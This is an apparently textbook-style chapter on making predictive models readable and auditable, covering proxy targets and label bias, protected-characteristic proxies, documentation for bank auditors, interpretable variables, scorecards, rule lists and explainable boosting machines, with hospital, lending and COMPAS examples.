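*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding a variable can make a model worse when its target is a proxy for the outcome of interest. Suppose a court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime but has records only of arrests, so rearrest becomes the target. Two defendants have equally long arrest records, but one lives in a district that the police patrol heavily. He probably committed fewer offences for the same number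 of arrests, and if people tend to carry on as before, he will probably commit fewer in future. But he is more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still there. A model that includes district would therefore raise his score, even though he is probably less likely to commit another crime.

In symbols, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded stand-in, X the variables already in the model and Z the candidate. Leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y, with a lower mean squared error, if

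sign E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = −sign E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

This means that, among cases with the same X, Z tends to rise with one outcome and fall with the other. The result assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with Z. The developer can calculate the covariance with Y′ from her data. Nobody recorded Y, so she has to argue for the sign of the covariance with Y from what she knows about policing. If the stand-in differs from the truth only by random error, more information generally helps, as the usual advice says.

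Zanger-Tishler and his co-authors then turned to the hospital study, using synthetic records that imitate the real ones. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 variables and the other with only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients. The researchers removed past costs and demographics together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the larger model perform worse.

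A bank's explanation is more useful to a person when it involves variables she can change. Ana can pay on time from now on, and her missed payment will drop out of the two-year window, but she can't change her age. People can often fake the variables they can change, as the poverty programmes found with income, so the best variables are easy to improve honestly and hard to misreport. A variable shouldn't be ruled out just because people can't change it, since a doctor, for example, needs to know a patient's age.

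It is harder to tell whether a variable causes the outcome or merely accompanies it. Suppose the bank finds that people who apply through its phone app repay more often, because most customers who have installed it so far have steady salaries. When the bank closes its branches, everyone has to use the app, and app use no longer helps to predict repayment. A cause, such as a heavy debt burden, is more likely to remain useful. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest testing whether a variable still helps to predict default once the others are known. An applicant's location, for instance, may add nothing once the bank knows their income and credit history. This test can expose some variables that merely accompany the outcome, but a variable that passes may still predict default only because it is linked to something the bank never measured. Kusner and Loftus point out that many causal explanations can fit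 the same data, so developers also need experiments and expert knowledge.

Finally, a lawyer has to say whether the bank may hold the information and whether the model may use it. The answers vary by country and use, and a variable that passes every other test can still fail this one.

### Why deleting a protected characteristic is not enough

Equality laws commonly restrict decisions based on protected characteristics such as race, sex or religion. Deleting the column for a protected characteristic, the obvious way to comply, does not always keep a model from disadvantaging a group. The hospital model had no column for race and still put Black patients at a disadvantage, mainly because of its target. A model can also disadvantage a group through a proxy, a variable that carries information about the missing one.

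In an invented town, 50 people in group A and 50 in group B receive a benefit. The benefits office wants to find claims that contain errors, and it checks everyone who is not fluent in the official language. One claim in five contains an error, in both groups and regardless of fluency.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 |
| Fluent | 45 | 15 |
| Flagged for a check | 5 (10%) | 35 (70%) |
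| Claims with an error | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the office finds | 1 | 7 |
| People checked whose claims were correct | 4 | 28 |

The rule does not use group membership, yet it flags people in B seven times as often. It also doesn't help the office find errors. The office finds eight in 40 checks, the number it could expect from drawing 40 names at random. These results may then distort the next model. If the office trains it on them and treats every unchecked claim as correct, the training data will show seven errors in B and one in A, although each group made ten.

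A developer can search for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic, here group, from the remaining variables, and testing it on people who weren't in its training data. In the town, this model would predict B for anyone who isn't fluent and A for everyone else. It would be correct for 45 people in A and 35 in B, or 80 out of 100, compared with about 50 for a coin toss. With a longer list of variables, she can leave them out one at a time and see which omissions make the predictions worse.

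The test has several limits. A success rate of 80% shows that the variables carry information about group, but not that the original model uses it. The result would be the same if the original model gave fluency no weight, so the developer must also compare how often that model flags each group. A low success rate doesn't rule out that the variables reveal group, because a simple second model may miss two variables that reveal it only in combination. If B had only two members out of 100, always guessing A would be right 98% of the time without using any variables. With small groups, she should therefore measure how well the second model ranks members of B above members of A. If two variables carry the same information, leaving out just one won't change the success rate.

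The test also does not settle what she should do with a proxy once she has found it. Fluency is a good basis for deciding whether to hire an interpreter but, on the figures above, a bad basis for deciding whether to check a benefit claim. Almost every variable carries some information about group membership, so a developer who deleted every proxy would have little left to predict with. Kusner and Loftus describe this as a choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data. They prefer to draw a causal diagram and ask whether a decision, such as whether to grant a visa, would have been the same if the applicant had a different religion. This is closer to what people mean by discrimination, but the answer depends on the diagram being accurate.

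### Keeping the characteristic for checks

All of these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. The bank can withhold a characteristic from the model and still keep it on file, though people disagree about whether it should. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions only because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race.

However, a list of people's ethnicity or religion can leak, and a future government or manager may use it to harm the people on it. Some applicants will refuse to give this information because they suspect the bank will use it against them, which leaves gaps in the data the auditor needs. The categories are also crude. The hospital study counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, even if they also identified as something else, so it could not examine people with more than one identity.

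The case for keeping the data is stronger where an organisation makes many consequential decisions, because the check is impossible without records, while most of the objections concern how the organisation stores them. The bank could keep the answers separate from the loan files and let only auditors see them, or it could survey a sample of applicants. Even this may be too risky for a small group that has reason to fear the authorities.

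People also disagree about whether the model should use the protected characteristic as an input. Supporters argue that this can make predictions more accurate for every group, while opponents fear that it will reinforce prejudice and widen inequalities. A bank can keep data on the characteristic for checks without taking a side in this dispute.

### What the auditor needs on file

An auditor who visits Ana's bank two years later finds a formula with three variables. She can't tell from the formula which other variables the developer tried, or why the target covers two years and not five, so she needs a written record of these choices.

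In its 2011 guidance to banks on models, the Federal Reserve called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. According to *What is SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management?*, a summary by the software vendor CIMCON, the guidance also asked for documentation that would let people unfamiliar with a model understand its operation, limitations and key assumptions. Sudjianto and Zhang, who wrote under this guidance, want validators to compare each model with simpler alternatives, state its assumptions and test them against the data.

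In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and treats documenting "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection" as part of validation. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of AI.

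So an auditor can't rely on this guidance to make a bank keep a useful file. The table outlines what such a file could contain for Ana's bank.

| Choice | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The aim of the decision, the stand-in, the alternatives and where they differ | Aim: repayment. Target: three months behind within two years. Misses later defaults |
| Past cases | Where they come from, their dates and who is missing | Loans granted from 2021 to 2023, so no refused applicants |
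| Variable kept | Who records it, when the value is known, why it should matter and how to check it | Missed payments: from the booking system, which can run late. Check against bank statements |
| Variable rejected | The reason, and what the model lost without it | Postcode: predicted ethnic group and added little accuracy |
| Protected characteristics | Which ones the bank holds, who can see them and how results differ between groups | Ethnic group: from a voluntary survey, open to auditors only |
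| Later changes | What changed, when, and who approved it | Weight on missed payments cut from 10 to 8, with the date and the manager's name |

Each entry should have a date. If the developer wrote down before training why a variable should matter, the auditor can compare that expectation with the weight that training produced. A reason written after training is less informative, because people can come up with a plausible explanation for almost any weight.

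A bank that buys its model may struggle to fill in the table, because the vendor may keep the code, data and methods to itself. The Federal Reserve still advises such a bank to understand the model's design and the data behind it. Before relying on the model, the bank should at least get the vendor to state the target and explain how it differs from what the bank wants to know.

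## Putting variables into a form overseers can read

A bank can choose sensible variables, document every one of them and still give its officers a model they cannot read, because training software often needs variables in a different form from the one people use. Some training methods, for example, work badly when one variable runs from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 3. Developers therefore standardise the values. They subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. Suppose the standard deviations at Ana's bank are 4 years in the job, 8 percentage points of debt payments and 1 missed payment. The loan model becomes

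points = 35 + 16 × (years in present job) − 8 × (debt payments) − 10 × (missed payments)

and Ana's values become −0.5, 1.25 and 0.5. She still scores 12, and every other applicant keeps the same score too. The model still has three variables with ordinary names. But the officer's screen now shows that Ana has been in her job for minus half a year. An officer who takes the formula literally will also think that one more year is worth 16 points, when it is worth 4.

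### Properties of a readable variable

People often call a variable interpretable if a human made it or its name is in plain words. Zytek and colleagues found this definition too loose and drew up a taxonomy of properties that a variable can have. Some of these matter for the model. A variable is predictive if it correlates with the target, and model-compatible if the model can accept it without an error. It is model-ready if it has the exact form that the developer used in training, as Ana's −0.5 does. The properties in the table, shown with examples from lending, matter more to the people who use the outputs.

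| Property | A variable has it if | Example without it | Example with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Users know the words and codes in its name | x₂ | Debt payments, % of income |
| Human-worded | Its description is what users would naturally say | Applicant has missed payments: FALSE | No missed payments |
| Understandable | It refers to a real quantity that users can reason about | Logarithm of income | Monthly income |
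| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it is related to the target | Month of birth | Missed payments |
| Abstract concept | It combines several variables into an idea that users already have | Number of late card payments | Payment reliability |
| Trackable | Users can find the records it came from | Missed payments: 1 | Missed payments: 1, with a link to the booking |
| Recomputable | Users know enough to calculate it from those records | Trend in account balance | Balance on 1 June minus balance on 1 January |

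The taxonomy calls recomputable variables "simulatable", a term Lipton uses for whole models. A human-worded variable is always readable, and a recomputable one is always trackable, but many of the properties can occur without each other. For instance, the colour of a car is easy to understand, but nobody expects it to predict the car's top speed.

A predictive variable may also make no sense to the person who has to act on it. One child-welfare screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a child's risk score, and could not see how missing information would make the child safer. One possible explanation is that the agency holds fuller records on families it has dealt with before, but the screener had no way to tell.

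Removing every such variable would be a mistake. *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a senior heart clinician who expected an 11-month-old patient to have no complications after surgery. The model predicted complications, partly because of a blood measurement that she had used only to detect carbon monoxide poisoning. It also gave weight to a preoperative blood test result that she had missed, which can point to anaemia. She changed her mind and planned to study the first measurement with her team. The paper doesn't report whether the child developed complications, so her first judgement may have been right. But if the developers had included only variables that clinicians already trusted, she would not have had the first measurement to consider.

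### What experts asked for

The taxonomy grew out of projects in five fields, where most of the experts knew little about machine learning. For the child-welfare project, described in *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 screeners in a Colorado county, who had five to ten minutes per case to decide whether the agency should investigate. The risk score reflected how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home within two years. It came from a lasso, a linear model whose training sets the weights of many unhelpful variables to zero, with more than 400 variables.

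Thirteen screeners tried a display that listed how much each variable had raised or lowered the score. They found lines such as "child has siblings: False" hard to interpret. The child's age appeared both as a number and as a series of true-or-false statements about age bands, so one line could show a large effect of age while another showed none. The researchers rewrote false statements as true ones ("child does not have siblings"), merged the overlapping lines and added up their contributions. They also showed only the ten largest contributions unless a screener asked for more. Developers call a contribution positive when it raises the score, but a higher score is worse for the child, so the researchers used the labels "risk factors" and "protective factors" instead.

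The heart clinicians' model used variables such as the average, standard deviation and trend of a child's pulse during surgery. The six clinicians, from the cardiac intensive care unit and cardiology department of a Chinese children's hospital, were not used to thinking in such figures. All six wanted to check the original records, and one said that doing so by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. The records can also reveal errors that don't show in a summary figure. While developing their tool, Cheng and colleagues traced an apparent cardiac arrest to a faulty sensor.

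The tool links each variable to the patient's records and highlights the period that affected it most. To find this period, it replaces a short stretch of the pulse curve with a straight line, recalculates the trend, and repeats this along the curve. Clinicians should look at the stretches whose replacement changes the trend most.

Security analysts also preferred the raw data. Some malicious programs generate long lists of internet addresses and try them until they reach the one the attacker has registered. A model used the number of failed lookups and the apparent randomness of the addresses to detect infected computers. Zytek and colleagues report that the analysts found the log itself more useful than these measures, because they had to read the addresses to decide whether an attack was under way.

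*MTV* (Liu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2021) describes six experts at a satellite company who watched for faults in about 37,000 signals from each spacecraft. The software filled in missing readings with estimates, which developers call imputation. The display showed estimates and real readings in the same way, which confused the experts, and they asked for a way to tell them apart. An engineer investigating a sudden drop in temperature first needs to know whether a sensor measured the drop or the software estimated it.

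### Translating in both directions

A developer therefore has to convert variables twice, once for the model and once for the overseer. Zytek and colleagues illustrate this with data on patches of forest in Colorado, which developers use to train models to predict the type of forest cover.

| Original record | Form for the model | Form for people |
|---|---|---|
| Wilderness area: Comanche Peak | Four columns: Rawah no, Neota no, Comanche Peak yes, Cache la Poudre no | Wilderness area: Comanche Peak |
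| Elevation: 3,179 m | 0.784 | 3,179 m |
| Elevation: 3,179 m | Medium (2,525 to 3,192 m), one of several equally wide bands | Subalpine |
| Nearest water: 450 m away horizontally, 56 m vertically | Two distances | 453 m away |
| Sunlight at 9 am, noon and 3 pm: 156, 231, 211 | Three numbers | Light level: high |
| Elevation missing | An estimate | The same estimate, marked as one |

A linear model cannot multiply a weight by a place name, so the developer gives each category its own yes/no column, a technique called one-hot encoding. She often leaves one category out because a "no" in every other column implies it, so the overseer has to infer that category. Carrillo and colleagues, who had this problem with their poverty estimates, call explanations that use such columns useless for humans. The columns also allow impossible cases. Screeners using the *Sibyl* tool could edit a variable to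 see how the score changed, and could mark a child as younger than one while another line still listed the child as between one and three. Encoding can also change how much of the output an attribution method assigns to a variable.

Neither converting the columns back into a category nor undoing standardisation loses information. To recover the elevation, the software multiplies 0.784 by the standard deviation, about 280 m, and adds the average, about 2,960 m. In a linear model, the category's contribution is the sum of its columns' contributions.

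Bands and totals lose information. The screeners often referred to age bands that follow a child's development, such as infant, toddler and teenager, which are easier to use than bands of equal width. The screeners were also overloaded with data, and Zytek and colleagues suggest combining referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one count. This saves time, but a screener who sees "3 referrals" can't tell which kinds of abuse people reported.

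Showing more detail than the model uses can mislead too. Suppose the bank's model recorded only whether an applicant had been in her job for less than five years. If the screen showed "three years", Ana might conclude that a fourth year would help her, when it would make no difference.

*Pyreal* (2023) is software that converts explanations back into readable form. In a house-price example from MIT CSAIL's course notes, *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, it replaces latitude and longitude with the name of a city. This is much easier to read, but two houses in the same city now look alike even if the model treats their locations very differently. In *Pyreal*'s own studies, users found the converted explanations more useful and less confusing. Its developers had not formally verified that such explanations stay true to the model, and left that to future work.

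### Grouping and detail

The experts disagreed on how much to combine the data. In *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, Zewe (2022) reports that the heart clinicians wanted to see the values behind the averages, while education researchers studying online courses wanted to group variables such as the number of forum posts under "participation".

A composite like this is quick to read, but it hides the values that produced it. Suppose a course defines participation as hours of video watched plus twice the number of homework attempts. One student watches ten hours and attempts no homework, while another watches two hours and makes four attempts. Both score 10, although their teacher would want to talk to them about different things. She can see the difference if the screen shows the formula and each student's figures, but not if it shows only "participation: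 low".

Developers can also misuse composites. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts reoffending and raises the predicted risk for Black defendants. Its developer could put race into a broad variable called "socioeconomic factors", and the explanation would no longer show the effect of race.

As a compromise, Cheng and colleagues' display groups related variables, such as all those calculated from the pulse, and lets clinicians open a group to see its members. All six clinicians liked the idea of grouping, though some wanted to see the individual variables and others only the groups. A group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, so increases and decreases can cancel out. If the average pulse adds 8 points of risk and the trend subtracts 8, the closed group shows zero and the clinician has little reason to open it. Showing increases and decreases separately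 would solve this.

Composites are reasonable for an officer with a few minutes per file if she can see the variables in them and look up the formula. An auditor should start with the separate variables because she has more time and has to consider that someone may have hidden something.

### What researchers have measured

Most of this advice comes from field experience. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the taxonomy's senior author, also co-wrote the papers on all five projects, so those papers are not independent confirmation. In the *Sibyl* study, the screeners read real case descriptions alongside synthetic data. The researchers relied on the screeners' comments and ratings, and did not measure whether the display led to better decisions.

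Zytek and colleagues also searched 19 leading journals and conferences for machine learning papers since 2015 that mention interpretable variables. Of the 106 they found, 30 gave some definition or measure. Only one tested directly with users how interpretable the variables were, by asking 35 people to calculate a variable's value from its formula.

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general measure, a questionnaire with eight statements for numerical variables and nine for categorical ones. People rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with each. The statements cover both what a variable means and why it might help predict the outcome. The researchers tested the questionnaire on 1,440 people, using nine variables from medicine, lending and hiring. It records how well people think they understand a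 variable, and people can be wrong about that.

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) then used such ratings to choose variables. They used two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one of medical measurements for identifying smokers. For each, they trained one model on the five most informative variables and another on the five that people had rated most understandable among the eight or nine most informative. In the medical data, age and weight replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the two outcomes) of about 75%, so using the more understandable variables barely reduced accuracy.

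The benefit to readers is less certain. In one test, 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with the more understandable variables scored 1.03 points higher for the phone company and 0.08 points higher for the medical data, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw two explanations of the same case side by side and picked the one they understood better. They chose the version with the more understandable variables in 185 of 300 comparisons for the phone company and 200 of 300 for the medical data, more often than chance would explain. Side-by-side comparisons can detect smaller differences, but overseers normally see only one explanation, so the ratings are closer to their situation. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and nobody tested whether they had understood what they read.

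One variable's score supports the taxonomy's distinction between readable and understandable variables. People rated "hearing (right)" fairly low, although both words are familiar. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that the units of measurement confused people.

A similar model that used all 24 medical variables reached about 83% accuracy. Cutting the list to five therefore reduced accuracy far more than choosing the five that people could understand did.

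## Limiting the number of variables and the form of the model

A developer can make a model more readable by shortening the list of variables, as with the smoking model, or by keeping more variables and simplifying the model's form, meaning the way it combines them. A short list is more useful to Ana's loan officer, who has to check each value against a document, while an auditor benefits more from a simple form because she wants to know how a variable affects every applicant's score.

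### Scorecards

A scorecard is a linear model with few variables and small whole-number weights, so anyone can add up the score on paper. Scorecards go back at least to the 1920s, when Ernest Burgess scored American prisoners from 0 to 21 to predict whether they would succeed on parole (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022, *FasterRisk*). Doctors use a scorecard called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reports that a panel of experts chose both the variables and the points.

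When data are available, the quick method is to choose a few variables, fit a linear model and round its weights. *Psychological AI* calls this select-regress-and-round. Rounding can spoil a good model, though. Liu and colleagues give the example of the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The rounded model ignores three variables and weights the other three equally. Tripling the weights before rounding would give 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, much closer to the original proportions, but the developer doesn't know in advance which multiplier is best.

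Ustun and Rudin instead make whole-number weights part of the training problem. Their method looks for the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of variables used)

Here n is the number of past cases, sᵢ is the score of case i, including a constant, and yᵢ is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. Each weight must be a whole number within a range set by the developer, such as −5 to 5. The first part of the formula is the prediction loss, which grows when a case with the outcome gets a low score or a case without it gets a high one. The second part adds a penalty of C₀ for each variable with a nonzero weight. If C₀ is 0.01 and removing a variable raises the loss from 0.400 to 0.406, the best card omits that variable, because the penalty falls by 0.01 while the loss rises by only 0.006.

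With 20 variables and 11 possible weights for each, there are more than 600 billion billion possible cards. The algorithm rules out large groups of them at once by proving that they cannot contain the best one. On a difficult artificial dataset, it took 9 minutes to find a good card and almost four hours to find the best. The proof that no better card exists for the training data is useful to a bank because, if the best five-variable card predicts badly, the bank knows that the limit of five is the cause and that a better training method won't help. The bank can also add requirements, such as at most three age thresholds, and compare the best cards with and without each one to see how much it worsens the predictions.

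*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) describes an earlier method for making yes/no decisions at a fixed threshold. The method counts wrong decisions instead of using a graded loss. Ustun and Rudin used it with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a card for screening for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which people stop breathing in their sleep.

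Liu and colleagues' method omits the proof and finishes within minutes. It adds variables one at a time, keeps the ten most promising lists at each step, and tries 20 multipliers before rounding. It produced the card below from the records of biopsy patients. The card estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, and its last column shows the calculation for an invented patient.

| Finding | Points | Patient aged 66 |
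|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | |
| Irregular shape | +4 | +4 |
| Circumscribed (well-defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | +2 | |
| Aged 60 or over | +3 | +3 |
| Total | | 2 |

The card's conversion table gives a risk of 50.0% for 2 points. If a colleague looks at the scan again and decides that the margin isn't well defined after all, the score rises to 7 and the risk to 71.4%, the figure for 5 points or more, so anyone who can add can see how much depends on that one reading.

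On patients not used in training, the card has an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.853. This means that if we pick one patient with a malignant lesion and one with a benign lesion at random, the card will give the first a higher score about 85% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. Ana's bank could use this one:

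1. If the applicant missed three or more payments in the last two years, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt payments exceed 40% of income and she has been in her job for less than a year, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Ana reaches the third rule and gets her loan. Software trains a rule list by collecting conditions that occur often in the data and searching for the selection and order that make the fewest mistakes, usually with a penalty for each rule. The officer reads only as far as the rule that fits, but an auditor cannot judge rule 2 by itself, because it applies only to people who did not fit rule 1.

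A decision tree is similar but can branch at every step. The standard training method picks the best split at each point and never changes it afterward. Newer methods search for the best tree as a whole. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, they work on yes/no variables and produce smaller trees that predict about as well.

### Additive models

The mammography card gives nothing for being 59 and three points for being 60. An additive model avoids such arbitrary steps by giving each variable a curve:

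output = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The constant β₀ is the starting point. The curve fᵢ gives the contribution of variable i at each of its values, and a linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line. The terms fᵢⱼ cover pairs of variables where the effect of one depends on the other. For instance, debt payments might count for more if an applicant is new in her job. A developer can draw such a term as a heat map, with one variable on each axis.

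The explainable boosting machine, the type of model that the city of Amsterdam chose for screening welfare applications, builds its curves from small decision trees. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes these trees as univariate, meaning each uses a single variable. Training starts with every curve flat at zero. The algorithm fits a small tree on the first variable to the model's remaining errors and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that variable's curve. It does the same for each of the other variables in turn, then repeats the cycle, often thousands of times. All the trees for a given variable, such as missed payments, add up to a single curve. Because the steps are small, a pattern shared by several variables isn't attributed entirely to whichever comes first.

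Caruana, Lou and colleagues, whose *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) made these models well known, first fit the best model without pairs of variables, then rank all possible pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors. They then test on held-out data to decide how many pairs to keep. *FlagGAM* (2026) lists several related models, some of which use small neural networks instead of trees to form the curves.

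To read a curve, find the variable's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. The developers centre each curve so that its average over the training cases is zero, which means that a point above zero raises the output compared with the average case. In Caruana and colleagues' model of deaths from pneumonia, the age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. These units are log odds, which a formula turns into a probability:

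probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A starting point of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. If everything else about a patient is average, being 45 lowers the risk to about 8% and being 86 raises it to about 14%.

### What the pneumonia curves revealed

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested machine learning for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Neural networks predicted deaths best. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have put them in danger.

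The researchers knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other similar patterns they contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more intensive treatment. The researchers instead used logistic regression, a linear model for yes/no outcomes, although it was less accurate.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the earlier project. The researchers suspected that, as with asthma, the cause was earlier and more aggressive treatment.

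Other curves reflected how hospitals had recorded the data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients. The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. Retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human or policy effects. The age curve also fell above 100, but the data included so few people that old that the fall probably meant nothing. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* presents a method for calculating confidence intervals around the curves, which help a reader recognise dips like this.

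The designers could leave the asthma curve alone if an insurance company only wanted to predict deaths under normal care, and Caruana calls the original model correct for that use in his slides. If the model were used to decide on treatment, they could set the curve to zero, so that asthma no longer affected the score directly, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Redrawing it would be closer to the truth, but doctors would have to supply the size of the increase, because the data contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. The underlying problem is that the hospital wants to know who would die if sent home, but the records show who died after treatment.

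Setting a variable's curve to zero may leave part of the pattern in place, because other variables can reproduce it. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine to identify people who had had a heart attack. At the threshold they chose, it detected a smaller share of these women than of these men, with an average gap of 12.8 percentage points. Setting every term that involved sex to zero still left a gap of 4.3 points. Adding separate constants for men and women cut it to 1.0. Separate thresholds for men and women did about as well, and they also worked for a boosted-tree model (many small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones), which nobody can read. The developers therefore didn't need an interpretable model to close the gap,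 but having one let them see where it came from.

Readers need subject knowledge to spot a false pattern in a curve. Doctors noticed the asthma curve because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They would have missed a false pattern that matched their expectations. The number of curves also matters. Caruana and colleagues built another model that uses 3,956 variables to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Rather than examine all 4,456 of its terms, they sorted the terms for each patient and looked at the largest. This model has the same simple form as the pneumonia model, but an auditor could not review it in the same way.

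### The two-variable model and Rudin's argument

The additive models in the hospital study predicted about as well as less readable models, although many developers assume that a model people can read will predict less well. For pneumonia, the additive model with pairs of variables had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the best of the less readable models that the researchers trained. For returns to hospital, the figures were 0.7833 and 0.7835.

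American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. By 2018 it had assessed more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear model with two variables, age and the number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, which has 137 variables. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports an accuracy of 65.4% for COMPAS and 66.6% for another of Dressel and Farid's models, which has seven variables.

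This is good evidence against buying COMPAS and weaker evidence about simple models in general. The company keeps the formula secret, so we can't rule out that COMPAS is linear too, as *Psychological AI* points out, or that it is a poor model. Both tools are also wrong about a third of the time. Dressel and Farid found that people recruited online, without legal training, did as well as COMPAS, which led some to doubt that such tools have any value. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated this experiment with nearly identical results, but the algorithms beat the people in three other datasets.

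In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop several of the scorecard methods, argues that complicated models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the variables are meaningful and well prepared. One of her examples is a rule list for the COMPAS data, which predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS. She adds that a post-hoc explanation can't match a complicated model everywhere, because an explanation that did could replace the model. She concludes that when a decision can ruin someone's life, developers should build a model that people can read, even though this takes more work.

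She also argues that developers can improve a model by reading it. In the case of the heart rates that hospitals had entered as zero, a developer who sees the curve can correct the data. Comparisons that train each model once on a finished dataset leave out this benefit.

### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin's explanation for why a simple model so often exists relies on the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In symbols, a model f belongs to the set if

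loss(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × loss(best model)

for some small ε that the developer chooses. When the outcome depends partly on chance or on facts that nobody recorded, as reoffending and repayment do, no model can predict it very well and many will do about equally well. The larger this set is, the likelier it is to include a simple model. This is an argument about probability, and the set may turn out to contain no simple model at all. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, who developed it in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), suggest a practical sign. If very different training methods reach about the same accuracy on a dataset, the set is probably large and it is worth looking for a simple model.

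Researchers can find many nearly optimal models even with few variables. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regression models from six yes/no variables in the COMPAS data. Liu and colleagues' software also returns many cards. On the mammography data, one of the others drops "oval shape" and gives one point for being 45 or over. Its AUC is 0.859, so the two cards perform about equally well, and a radiologist could pick the one whose findings she can check more reliably.

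Individual patients may still get different results. The 66-year-old with the irregular, well-defined lesion gets 3 points on the second card, which its own conversion table also turns into a risk of 50.0%. But a 50-year-old with an oval lesion and none of the other findings has a risk of 22.8% on the first card and 34.6% on the second. If her hospital acted on risks above 30%, her treatment would depend on which card the developer picked. The developer should therefore record the alternatives along with the choice, and the hospital could review more closely the patients for whom good models give different risks.

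### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The results for COMPAS and pneumonia predate tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables of data. Given a bank's past cases and a new case, these models predict the new case's outcome without further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model, including the explainable boosting machine and three foundation models, on 51 datasets. Foundation models did best on small datasets. The best results overall came from combining several types of model, which makes the system far more complex than a scorecard.

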